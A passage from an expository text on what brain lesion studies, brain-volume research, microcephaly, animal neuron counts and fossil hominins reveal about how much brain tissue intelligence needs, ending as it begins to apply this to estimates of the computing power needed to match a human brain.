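Most of the people described so far grew up with tissue missing or had a rare disease. Strokes, tumours and head wounds in adults are much more common, so researchers can compare hundreds of patients to see whether the amount of damage or its location matters more. The American psychologist Karl Lashley studied the same question in rats in the 1920s, and his answer influenced the field for decades.

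### Lashley's rats

Lashley destroyed part of each rat's cortex, from a few per cent to well over half, let the animal recover and counted its errors as it learned a maze. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that errors rose with the amount of cortex destroyed, especially in harder mazes, and hardly depended on where the damage was. He called this mass action. If this held for people, intelligence would depend on the total amount of working cortex and very little on which parts were damaged.

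Walter Hunter, another psychologist, objected in 1930 that a rat finds its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. A large wound might remove more of these than a small one, so errors would rise with the size of the wound even if every patch of cortex had a fixed job. Lashley replied that rats he had blinded did better in the maze than rats that had lost their visual cortex, so the visual cortex must do something besides process sight. That's a decent reply, but it doesn't show that location is irrelevant. His larger wounds also cut across several cortical areas, and some went deep enough to damage the hippocampus. Lashley himself found that rats lost the ability to tell visual patterns apart only when the damage reached the visual cortex.

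One of the main studies of brain-damaged adults found that human intelligence depends on specific brain areas. The result could have fit Lashley's view instead. Ralph Adolphs, who took part in the study, told Caltech's news service that one possibility was that intelligence depends on no specific areas and "just has to do with how the whole brain functions".

### How lesion mapping works

That finding comes from lesion mapping. Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012), in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, applied the technique to 182 American men who had survived penetrating head wounds in the Vietnam War. The men took the tests between 2003 and 2006, at an average age of 58, so the effects had lasted more than 30 years.

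A specialist traced the damage on every slice of each man's CT scan. Software then warped each scan to fit a standard template, so that a given point marked the same place in every brain, and divided the template into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, the team compared the scores of men with damage there to those of men without it. They skipped voxels damaged in fewer than four men. With so many comparisons, some differences will look large by chance, so they applied a statistical correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms under 5%.

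They mapped *g*, short for general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a single number that measures what the tests have in common. They calculated it from the subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test.

Lower scores were associated with damage to parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, mostly on the left, and especially with damage to the white matter connecting them. Wound size had no detectable effect. This is evidence against mass action, but only for wounds that men could survive and still complete a long set of tests.

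Gläscher, Rudrauf, Adolphs and colleagues (2010) had already done a similar study of 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, and reached a similar map. Their patients' brain damage came from strokes, infections, head injuries and epilepsy operations, so the agreement with the veterans' results is unlikely to be specific to gunshot wounds. Both maps fit an older theory, based on scans of healthy people, that intelligence depends on frontal and parietal areas working together.

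### The multiple-demand network

John Duncan, a neuroscientist in Cambridge, has a more specific proposal. When healthy people do tasks in a scanner, hard versions produce more activity than easy ones in roughly the same patches of cortex, whether the task involves memory, attention or switching between rules. Duncan calls these patches the multiple-demand network. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists its parts as strips along the outer side of the frontal lobes, a groove in the parietal lobes, the front of the insula and two smaller frontal areas, one of which helps direct the eyes.

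Duncan thinks the network breaks a problem into steps and applies the right rule at each step. Patients with extensive frontal damage sometimes fail to follow a rule even though they can repeat it correctly, a failure that *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* calls goal neglect.

If the theory is right, damage to the network should lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems where prior knowledge is little help. Crystallised intelligence, which covers vocabulary and general knowledge, declines less after brain damage. A standard IQ score combines the two.

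Woolgar and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, tested 80 patients with damage in the cortex. Damage inside the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage outside it did not. They argued that older studies had no clear findings because those studies compared crude groups, such as frontal patients against everyone else, even though each lobe contains both critical and less critical tissue.

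Figures in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) suggest that patients' IQs were roughly 1.6 points lower for each cubic centimetre of damage inside the network. The 32 patients averaged an IQ of 96 on the Culture Fair test, a set of puzzles with shapes, against 107 for healthy controls. Among the patients, IQ correlated at −0.53 with the volume of network damage. The standard deviations were 22 points for IQ and 7.3 cubic centimetres for damage, and the estimate is 0.53 × 22 / 7.3. With so few patients, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 points per cubic centimetre.

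On that estimate, losing 10 cubic centimetres of the network, less than 2% of the cortex, lowers an adult's score by about 16 points. Larger losses can't keep lowering scores at that rate, because anyone who had lost a hemisphere would then score far below zero. But the estimate shows that a trained adult brain responds to damage very differently from the brain of the Chicago girl, who scored at or above average on most tests with about 55% of the usual hemisphere volume.

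Total damage was only weakly related to IQ in these patients (a correlation of −0.19, which could be chance). So Lashley seems to have been wrong about the cortex as a whole but closer to right about this network, where people with more damage do worse. But the contrast between the network and the rest of the cortex is less sharp than this suggests. For damage in the remaining cortex, leaving out one other large network and a few border areas, the same arithmetic gives a loss of about 1 IQ point per cubic centimetre. That relationship did not pass the team's statistical threshold, but 32 patients are too few to distinguish it from the network's slope of 1.6.

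### The case for the right frontal lobe

Lisa Cipolotti's group in London disputes the network's role. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain, using 12 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person has to choose the piece that completes the pattern.

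| Group | People | Correct out of 12 | Gap from controls, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 165 | 8.7 | – |
| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Right-sided damage elsewhere | 42 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Left-sided damage elsewhere | 39 | 8.0 | 4 |

The last column is a simple conversion that treats the spread of the controls' scores as 15 points and doesn't adjust for age. Cipolotti and colleagues found no reliable difference between the controls and the patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, but each of those groups had about 40 people, so the results are also consistent with a real loss of eight points.

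In this study, patients with damage to the multiple-demand network scored about the same as patients without it, and the extent of the damage made no difference. Cipolotti and colleagues also point out that the 2010 study had only nine patients with purely parietal damage, compared with 20 in theirs. Among the 2010 study's patients with frontal damage, they note, the effect of network damage was no longer significant after adjusting for damage outside the network.

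These criticisms are fair, but the London test of the network was weak. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some network damage, which left only 23 for comparison. The team also measured the extent of damage as the share of each patient's lesion that fell inside the network, not as a volume. A tiny lesion entirely inside the network would score 100%, while a huge lesion half inside it would score 50% despite destroying far more of it. Smith and colleagues, who used volumes, found the effect again, even after excluding nine patients who had also been in the 2010 study. Cipolotti and colleagues say their results don't rule the network out.

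The two groups do agree that frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence. In 2025 Joseph Mole, Cipolotti and colleagues gave 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain two new reasoning tests, one of analogies and one of deduction. Those with right frontal damage made about 15% more mistakes than other patients and healthy people.

### Why the maps disagree about left and right

The largest study to date, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), analysed 473 patients from an Iowa registry, using 23 tests of language, memory, speed and spatial skill. Low general ability (*g*) was associated mainly with damage where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to the white matter of the left hemisphere. These locations differ from those reported in the earlier studies.

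| Study | Patients | What they took | Damage most clearly linked to low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gläscher and colleagues | 241 | Many different tests, combined into *g* | Frontal and parietal cortex, the fibres between them, the frontal pole |
| Barbey and colleagues | 182 | Wechsler test, combined into *g* | Left frontal and parietal cortex and the fibres between them |
| Woolgar and colleagues | 80 | Puzzles with shapes and letters | Multiple-demand network |
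| Cipolotti and colleagues | 227 | Puzzles with shapes | Right frontal lobe, and the left to a lesser degree |
| Sozer and colleagues | 473 | 23 tests, combined into *g* | Left temporal, parietal and occipital junction and white matter |

The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. The studies that implicate the left hemisphere all combined many tests, several of which require words, while the study that implicates the right used only shapes. In an earlier, smaller study by Cipolotti's group, right frontal damage lowered scores on Raven's puzzles and left frontal damage lowered scores on a verbal reasoning test. But Sozer and colleagues used about as many visual tests as verbal ones, so their left-sided result doesn't come simply from an excess of verbal tests. They leave open whether it comes from the language that almost any test involves, if only in the instructions.

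The choice of patients matters at least as much. Cipolotti's team excluded anyone who did badly at naming pictures or had clear problems with perception. Damage around the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes, the area that stands out in the Iowa map, very often impairs naming, so the London sample largely excluded the people with the most damage there. The London finding that damage outside the frontal lobes does little harm therefore applies to people whose language remained intact after that damage.

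Sozer and colleagues also describe two patients who show why a single low score is hard to interpret. Both scored low on tests of visual and spatial ability. One had damage on the right, in an area linked to spatial skill, and had average *g*. The other had damage on the left and low *g*, and this patient's spatial ability looked normal once the team accounted for the low *g*.

### Reasoning without language

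The left hemisphere's prominence raises the old question of whether people reason in words, in which case damage to language would also damage thought. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think* (2018) describes a test of this idea by Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan, Facundo Manes and Evelina Fedorenko. In 80 patients, they measured how far each lesion overlapped with the multiple-demand network and with the language areas, which lie next to each other in the frontal lobe. Damage to the network predicted lower fluid intelligence, but damage to the language areas did not. The pattern was reversed for a language task, so the two results together form a double dissociation.

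The correlation between network damage and fluid intelligence was only about −0.30, so the damage accounted for around 9% of the differences in how much ability the patients had lost. The 80 patients were the same people as in the 2010 study, so this new analysis doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. Since the researchers had excluded people with obvious aphasia, the study also couldn't show what happens when language is almost gone.

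In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with very large lesions of the left hemisphere who had lost most of their grammar. They could not reliably tell a sentence such as "the man killed the lion" from its reverse. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and they solved sums with brackets, where the order of the steps matters. One of them had earlier passed tests that required him to work out what another person wrongly believed.

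In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used such cases to argue that language is mainly a tool for communicating, not for thinking. They add that healthy people's language areas are mostly inactive during arithmetic, logic puzzles and other demanding nonverbal tasks.

Some results suggest that reasoning does depend on language. Juliana Baldo and colleagues reported in 2005 that people with worse aphasia also did worse on Raven's puzzles and on a card-sorting test. But a large stroke on the left could easily damage both the language areas and the areas next to them, which would produce that pattern even if reasoning never used language. The handful of people who reason well with hardly any grammar are stronger evidence than a correlation, because they show that an adult can reason that way. They had all used language for decades before they lost it, though,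 so their cases can't show whether a child could learn to reason this way without it.

An adult can therefore lose a large part of the left hemisphere, and language with it, and still solve problems. The same person would score very poorly on an ordinary verbal IQ test.

### What an IQ score leaves out: memory

A person can also lose an essential ability without a drop in IQ. Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient H.M., was 27 when the surgeon William Scoville operated on him in 1953 to stop his epilepsy. Scoville removed tissue from both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. Molaison's IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years later, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures. He scored 67 on a memory scale that, like the IQ test, has an average of 100.

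Brenda Milner, the psychologist who tested him, found that he could repeat a string of numbers and remember it for as long as he kept rehearsing. He forgot it once something distracted him. He greeted people he had met many times as if they were strangers. But over three days he got steadily better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, although each day he believed he had never tried it before. So learning a skill and remembering an event depend at least partly on different brain tissue.

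An IQ test hardly measures the ability H.M. lost, which was forming new lasting memories. The vocabulary and general knowledge questions test what a person learned years ago, and each puzzle takes only a few minutes. Someone with H.M.'s injury can reason through a problem that short, but cannot take on a project that requires remembering yesterday's work. The tissue H.M. lost was a tiny part of his brain, and no lesion map based on IQ scores would have shown that it was important.

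### What an IQ score leaves out: running a life

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described another kind of loss in 1985. Their patient, E.V.R., was a successful accountant. When he was 35, a surgeon removed a tumour along with the underside of his frontal lobes. His IQ afterwards was in the top few per cent. But he then put his savings into a business with a partner of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He also lost several jobs and divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing each one's seating plan, menu and atmosphere.

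Duncan thinks that many patients with frontal damage have a normal IQ because they were given the wrong kind of test. In 1995 he and his colleagues found three such patients who did well on the Wechsler test but much worse on the Culture Fair, which depends less on stored knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that the question is still open, because Daniel Tranel and colleagues found no link between frontal damage and scores on a Wechsler subtest that closely resembles Raven's puzzles.

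A better test of fluid intelligence would detect some of the deficits that the usual tests miss, but not all of them. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on most of the standard tests for it. When the patients were sent to a shopping street with a list of errands and some simple rules, all three did badly. They also did badly when they had to divide 15 minutes among six small tasks.

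Smith and colleagues used a later version of that second task, in which people imagine a job interview at a hotel. They have nine minutes for three sorting jobs, far too little to finish any of them, and should spend about the same time on each. The clock faces away from them, so they must remember to check it. Patients missed the ideal division of time by 335 seconds on average, and healthy people by 158. Adjusting for IQ did not remove the gap. This fits earlier results from the same group, reported in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*. Roca and colleagues (2014) say there that lower fluid intelligence fully explains patients' poor results on several classic tests, but not their trouble with managing several goals at once.

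Smith and colleagues considered whether these failures came from damage to a second network, a set of areas that is active when people imagine scenes or think about themselves, or whether no single network was responsible. The amount of damage to the second network made no difference. The patients with the worst results had lesions scattered all over the cortex, and doing badly at one lifelike task was a poor predictor of how they would do at another. The researchers suspect that everyday decisions combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can impair them. With 32 patients, this is only a suggestion. Puzzle tests may depend mostly on a fairly small part of the cortex, while running one's own life seems to use much more of it.

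The tests also miss social and emotional skills. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence* cites a study of 152 Vietnam veterans in which particular lesions, including some low in the right frontal lobe, were associated with poorer understanding of emotions, even after the researchers controlled for ordinary intelligence.

### Where lesion maps go wrong

Stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so two areas that share an artery often die together. Suppose reasoning depends on area A and not on its neighbour B. If most people who lose B in a stroke have also lost A, people with damage to B will reason badly on average, and a map of the areas linked to poor reasoning will include both. Cipolotti and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by simulating deficits. They decided in advance which areas would matter, calculated the score each patient would then have, and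 ran the usual voxel-by-voxel analysis, which tended to put the deficit in the wrong place. Their own method, which separately models how often two places are damaged together, did better. Including patients with tumours and wounds as well as strokes also helps, because these destroy tissue in different patterns.

A lesion can also impair tissue it doesn't touch by cutting the fibres that lead there, which is probably why white matter stands out in several of the maps. Sozer and colleagues laid each lesion over a map of fibre routes in healthy people to estimate which areas it had cut off from each other. Low *g* went with widespread disconnection in the left hemisphere, most strongly between the temporal lobe and the frontal and parietal lobes. The fibre map came from other people's brains, so it is only a guide to what any one patient had lost. *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human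 cognition* measured tissue activity instead of lesion location, and found critical areas that were larger and more spread out than on ordinary lesion maps. The usual maps may therefore understate how much cortex a task uses.

Researchers mostly have to guess how intelligent a patient was before the injury. British researchers often ask patients to read aloud words with odd spellings, such as "aisle", because people who can pronounce them tend to have had a high IQ, and the skill usually survives brain damage. But damage to the language areas can impair it, and the test would then underestimate both the person's earlier ability and how much they lost. The Vietnam veterans are a rare exception because they had taken an army aptitude test when they enlisted. A 1986 analysis found that this score predicted their general intelligence after the injury better than the size or location of the wound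 did.

Studies often leave out the worst-affected patients. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* reports that, of 78 frontal patients who could not be included, 60 had little or no test data because they could not cope with the tests. Most of the 60 had very large lesions. Leaving such patients out makes frontal damage look milder than it is and hides the effect of lesion size that Lashley was looking for.

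A map also cannot show the effect of damage to tissue that was intact in everyone in the sample. The veterans had no damage to the deep structures, presumably because few men survive being shot there. The maps in the table cover the cerebral hemispheres, but *Causally Mapping the Cerebellum in Children and Young Adults* found lower full IQ and fluid reasoning scores in tumour patients with damage to particular parts of the cerebellum, mostly towards the back.

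An area left blank on a lesion map may still be needed for intelligence. Cipolotti's patients all had damage on only one side of the brain, so if either hemisphere can do a job alone, their scores would barely change. Losing the same area on both sides might be catastrophic, as it was for H.M.'s memory after a surgeon removed matching tissue from both hemispheres.

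## Brain size and intelligence across people and species

Most of the patients described so far lost brain tissue to illness or injury, so their scores reflect both having less brain and the effects of whatever destroyed it. Healthy people's brains also differ in size by hundreds of cubic centimetres, and researchers have scanned tens of thousands of people to see whether having more tissue helps.

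### Brain volume and IQ in healthy people

People's brain size correlates weakly with their intelligence test scores. A correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise in perfect step. The first MRI study, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students, and estimates fell as samples grew. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of about 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Published results averaged 0.30 and unpublished results 0.17, so journals had evidently favoured larger correlations.

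In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) updated the analysis with more than three times as many people and got the same figure for healthy samples. They also defined 432 reasonable ways to choose and combine the studies. These gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, most of them in the 0.20s.

The main dissenters, Gignac and Bates (2017), argue in *Brain Volume and Intelligence* that the correlation is about 0.40 and that short, crude tests make it look weaker. The 2022 data partly support them, since the correlation was 0.31 in studies with the best tests and 0.19 in those with good ones. But no version of the 2022 analysis reached 0.40.

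A single large sample avoids the problem of selective publication, especially if the researchers commit to their analysis in advance. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) did both in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, using data from 13,608 British adults over 40. After adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores. The test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and people who took it twice often got quite different scores. Correcting for that noise raises the correlation to about 0.25. Grey matter contributed more than white matter.

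*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) also used UK Biobank data but combined four tests, and found a correlation of 0.28 between brain size and general intelligence. The link doesn't come from a single spot in the brain. *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations with neurobiological cortical profiles* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) examined almost 300,000 points on the cortex in 38,379 people, and found no measurement at any point with an association with general ability stronger than 0.17.

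Most people in these large samples were middle-aged or older, and a small brain at 70 may have shrunk. *Plasma metabolites in early adulthood are associated with midlife cognitive performance*, for example, treats low volume in midlife partly as a sign of tissue loss. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2022 average was 0.24 in children and adolescents too.

### What a correlation of 0.24 means

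Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in IQ goes along with variation in brain volume. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher IQ about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guessing an IQ of 100 for everybody would give a typical error of 15 points, and guessing from brain volume would reduce that only to 14.6.

A correlation of 0.24 means that people with one standard deviation more brain volume score, on average, 0.24 standard deviations higher in IQ, or 3.6 points. In Nave and colleagues' data, an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume was associated with about two more IQ points.

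### Does the extra tissue cause the higher score?

Well-off parents might give their children better food and better schools. If food enlarged the brain and schooling raised test scores, brain size and test scores would be correlated even if brain size had no effect on intelligence. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem because they usually grow up in the same home.

Early comparisons within families found no link between brain size and intelligence. In *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (2000), Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues reported that the sister with the larger brain did not tend to score higher. But studies of that period had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (2019), Lee, McGue and colleagues studied 1,022 people and found a within-family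 correlation of 0.18. They found 0.19 in a second sample of 2,698, using head circumference in place of brain volume. Both figures are corrected for imprecise measurement, so they should be compared with Nave's corrected 0.25. By that comparison, most of the link remains within families.

If a larger brain raises intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores. Variants that raise scores need not enlarge the brain, since they could instead improve connections between neurons. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly tied to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 most strongly tied to IQ affected volume in the same direction, compared with about 122 expected by chance.

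The pattern weakens when researchers add more variants from larger studies. Lee and Morris suspect that total volume is a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain critical regions. That seems the most sensible reading, and it fits with the loose correlation between volume and neuron numbers. A larger brain probably does cause slightly higher intelligence on average, but volume is a poor measure of whatever matters.

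### Halving the brain on paper

We can use these figures to predict roughly how much losing half the brain would lower a person's IQ. In Cox and colleagues' sample, brain volume averaged 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111, or 9.5% of the average. If we round that to 10%, halving the volume is a drop of five standard deviations. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, the predicted loss is 18 points, which would take an average person to an IQ of 82.

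Other reasonable inputs give quite different answers.

| Correlation | One standard deviation, as a share of average volume | Predicted loss from halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 10% | 18 points |
| 0.24 | 8%, roughly the figure among men alone or women alone | 22.5 points |
| 0.10, the lowest estimate in the 2022 analysis | 10% | 7.5 points |
| 0.40, Gignac and Bates's estimate | 10% | 30 points |

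A hemispherectomy removes about 40% of the brain's mass, so the first row predicts a loss of about 14 points, to an IQ of 86. The surgical patients scored lower than that, averaging 60 in the Hopkins series and about 71 in Paul's more selected group, but their scores fell by only about two points after surgery. The predicted loss lies between this small drop and the patients' much larger gap from the average IQ of 100. This gives the prediction only limited support, because the patients' disease both lowered their final scores and made the drop look small.

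The bigger problem is that the straight line extends far beyond the data. Cox and colleagues excluded anyone whose measurements were more than four standard deviations from the average. That put the lower limit for brain volume at about 724 cubic centimetres, so their sample could not have included a brain of half the average size. Nave and colleagues also note that the link seems to weaken or vanish among people with the smallest and largest brains. If volume is only a stand-in for the real cause, there is no particular reason to expect the line to hold when tissue is lost in another way. Surgery removes one hemisphere, while a healthy small brain has both, with all the usual areas.

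The line relating brain size to intelligence fails even within the normal range of sizes. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports a set of British scans in which men's brains averaged 1,187 cubic centimetres and women's 1,073. Depending on its slope, the line predicts that men should score two to five points higher on average, but they don't. Women tend to have a thicker cortex, which may partly explain this. The University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* reports that people with megalencephaly, an abnormally large brain, typically score below average.

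So 18 points is a guess with a wide margin of error. It makes it unlikely that half of a healthy brain contributes nothing to test scores, but we can't use it to predict how many points a particular person would lose.

### People born with very small brains

Primary microcephaly, a rare genetic condition, results in something closer to a uniformly smaller brain. The faulty genes, most often *ASPM*, disrupt the division of the cells that produce neurons, so the fetus makes too few neurons rather than losing existing tissue. The brain has all its main parts, though the cortex has simpler folds and is disproportionately small.

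In people with primary microcephaly, the smallest adult brains are about 400 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's, and many are somewhat larger. Their IQs are mostly between about 30 and 70, or a little higher. Many learn to talk and look after themselves in basic ways. Sandrine Passemard and colleagues reported in 2016 that *ASPM* mutations spare the hippocampus and that long-term memory is well preserved in patients with these mutations.

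The trend between brain size and IQ in healthy people predicts IQs of 75 to 82 for brains of 400 to 600 cubic centimetres. Most people with primary microcephaly score well below that. Either IQ falls more steeply with size in very small brains, or the mutations that cause the condition do other harm, such as sending neurons to the wrong places, or both.

The girl in Chicago who was born without a left hemisphere had average or better scores, even though her one hemisphere and cerebellum together probably came to about 700 cubic centimetres, not much more than the larger microcephalic brains. One normal hemisphere evidently works much better than two badly undersized ones, so total volume can't explain the difference between her and the people with microcephaly.

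Milder microcephaly tends to affect intelligence less. Doctors usually define microcephaly as a head circumference more than two standard deviations below average. In 1977 Clifford Sells measured about 1,000 pupils in ordinary Seattle classrooms, and around 2% met this definition. Their mean IQ was 99.5, against 105 for the others. The true gap is larger, because children with severe disabilities would not have been in those classrooms. Helen Dolk's 1991 analysis of a large American birth study avoided this problem by grouping children by head size at age one. At seven, about a tenth of those whose heads had been two to three standard deviations below average had an IQ of 70 or less, as did about half of those with even smaller heads. Many of these children had suffered infections or injuries that harmed the brain in other ways too.

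### Neurons in other animals

Brain size varies much more between species than among people. The 2015 meta-analysis warns that the link between brain size and intelligence among people does not justify treating size as a direct measure of intelligence, including in other animals and across evolution. An elephant's brain, for example, weighs three times as much as a human's.

Neuron counts give a more sensible ranking. Most of the figures below come from the same method as the human total of 86 billion. Birds have no layered cortex like ours, so for them the last column gives the count for the pallium, the part of the brain that does similar work.

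| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 490 g | about 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 28 billion | about 7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
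| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but almost 98% of them are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has about a third as many as ours. This fits the evidence from people born without a cerebellum. The elephant figures come from a single animal, and the gorilla figures are partly extrapolated.

Crows and parrots show that intelligent behaviour can require little brain volume. A macaw's brain is a quarter of the size of a rhesus monkey's but has slightly more neurons in the part most important for intelligence, because the cells are small and tightly packed. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens tests designed for apes, covering quantities, cause and effect, and social cues. At four months old, with about a sixth of a chimpanzee's number of cortical neurons, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees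 and orangutans on most of the tests, though not on the spatial ones. These tests measure a narrow range of abilities, and a bird and an ape may solve the same task in different ways.

The number of cortical neurons doesn't cleanly rank species by intelligence either. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, about twice the human number. Some researchers doubt the count, but the fact that whales don't build anything is not a strong argument against it.

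With 55% of the usual hemisphere volume, the Chicago girl would have about 9 billion cortical neurons at normal density, roughly as many as a gorilla. She reads and does arithmetic better than most people her age, and no gorilla has learned to do either the way a child does. The number of cortical neurons therefore can't explain the difference between them. The difference must come from how the neurons connect, from what human genes prepare the brain to learn, or from growing up among people who talk. For this reason, another species' neuron count is a poor guide to the minimum needed for human thought.

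### Two small-brained relatives

Fossils of extinct human species may offer a better comparison, because these species were much more closely related to us than apes are. Two of them lived at the same time as our species or its near ancestors and had brains about a third the size of ours, or a little more.

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. The one fairly complete skull belonged to an individual just over a metre tall, with a brain of about 426 cubic centimetres. Few researchers still think this was a modern human with microcephaly, as several first argued, because similar small fossils about 700,000 years old have been found elsewhere on the island. Stone tools and dwarf elephant bones, some with cut marks, lie in the same cave layers as the skeletons. The discoverers suggested that *floresiensis* hunted in groups, but nobody knows whether they killed the elephants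 or found them dead. The discoverers also suggested that they used fire, but later work dated the cave's clear hearths to 41,000 years ago or less, and modern humans probably made them.

*Homo naledi*, from a South African cave system, lived roughly 300,000 years ago and had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. In 2023 Lee Berger's team announced that it had buried its dead and scratched patterns on the cave walls. Most of the peer reviewers found the evidence inadequate, and other specialists published similar criticisms. Berger's team has since defended the claims. If they are right, a brain well under half the size of ours was enough for behaviour that archaeologists usually take as a sign of symbolic thought. But it is still disputed whether *Homo naledi* made the marks and pits, so they are too uncertain a basis for estimating how much brain tissue intelligence needs.

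The stone tools on Flores are firmer evidence, but they don't show much. A captive bonobo called Kanzi, with a brain of similar size, learned to strike sharp flakes from stones, although less skilfully than early toolmakers. A skull also preserves only the volume and rough surface of the brain, so it can't show how many neurons the brain had or whether its owner could talk.

### Why keep such an expensive organ?

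The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. In a child of around five, that share is closer to two-thirds. A large head also makes birth more dangerous. If much of the brain did nothing useful, people born with less of it would have needed less food and survived more often, so the brain should have shrunk over many generations. Schoenemann and colleagues similarly infer from the severe disadvantages of growing larger brains that they must have brought some benefit. Lee and colleagues suggest that this benefit was general intelligence.

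Evolution trims neural tissue when its benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks. Blind cavefish, for example, have lost much of the brain region that handles sight. Brain size can also change quickly. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and within a few generations the two groups differed in brain size by about a tenth. The large-brained females did better at a learning task that involved numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young.

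This is a strong argument against the idea that most of the human brain is idle, but a much weaker argument that people need all of it to think. Suppose an adult's resting body uses 1,500 kilocalories a day and the brain uses 300 of them. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain would then use about 20 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in three almonds. Even allowing for the added burdens in childhood and at birth, a modest advantage might have been enough to outweigh them. The argument establishes only that the benefits of the last bit of tissue slightly outweighed its drawbacks, on average, in the conditions our ancestors lived in.

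The advantage of a large brain also may not show up in an IQ test. Spare tissue might have protected people against head injuries, infections and old age, or helped them throw accurately or remember who had cheated whom. In 1999 the psychologist John Skoyles pointed to people with normal IQs whose brains were no larger than those of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. He proposed that large brains evolved for expertise, such as a hunter's knowledge of tracks built up over decades. Nobody has tested that directly, but a person could lose such a capacity and still do well on an IQ test.

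Some researchers think human brains have begun to shrink again. A 2021 study, covered by Neuroscience News, dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago and suggested it was connected to the growth of collective intelligence, because people who can rely on others' knowledge need less of their own. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the skulls the following year and found no sign of the decrease.

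## What missing tissue implies for estimates of computing hardware

Some people reason with one hemisphere, and a few do so without a cerebellum. A computer that matches human thinking might therefore need less computing power than estimates for the whole brain suggest. How much less depends on whether the estimate is based on synapses or neurons, because half the cortex holds a large share of the brain's synapses but a small share of its neurons.

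Later writers most often start from the estimate in Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough to build a bridge but doesn't show the fewest that would be enough.

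### Counting signals

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith's main method multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes arrive and by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce each arrival.

| Quantity | Low | High |
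|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

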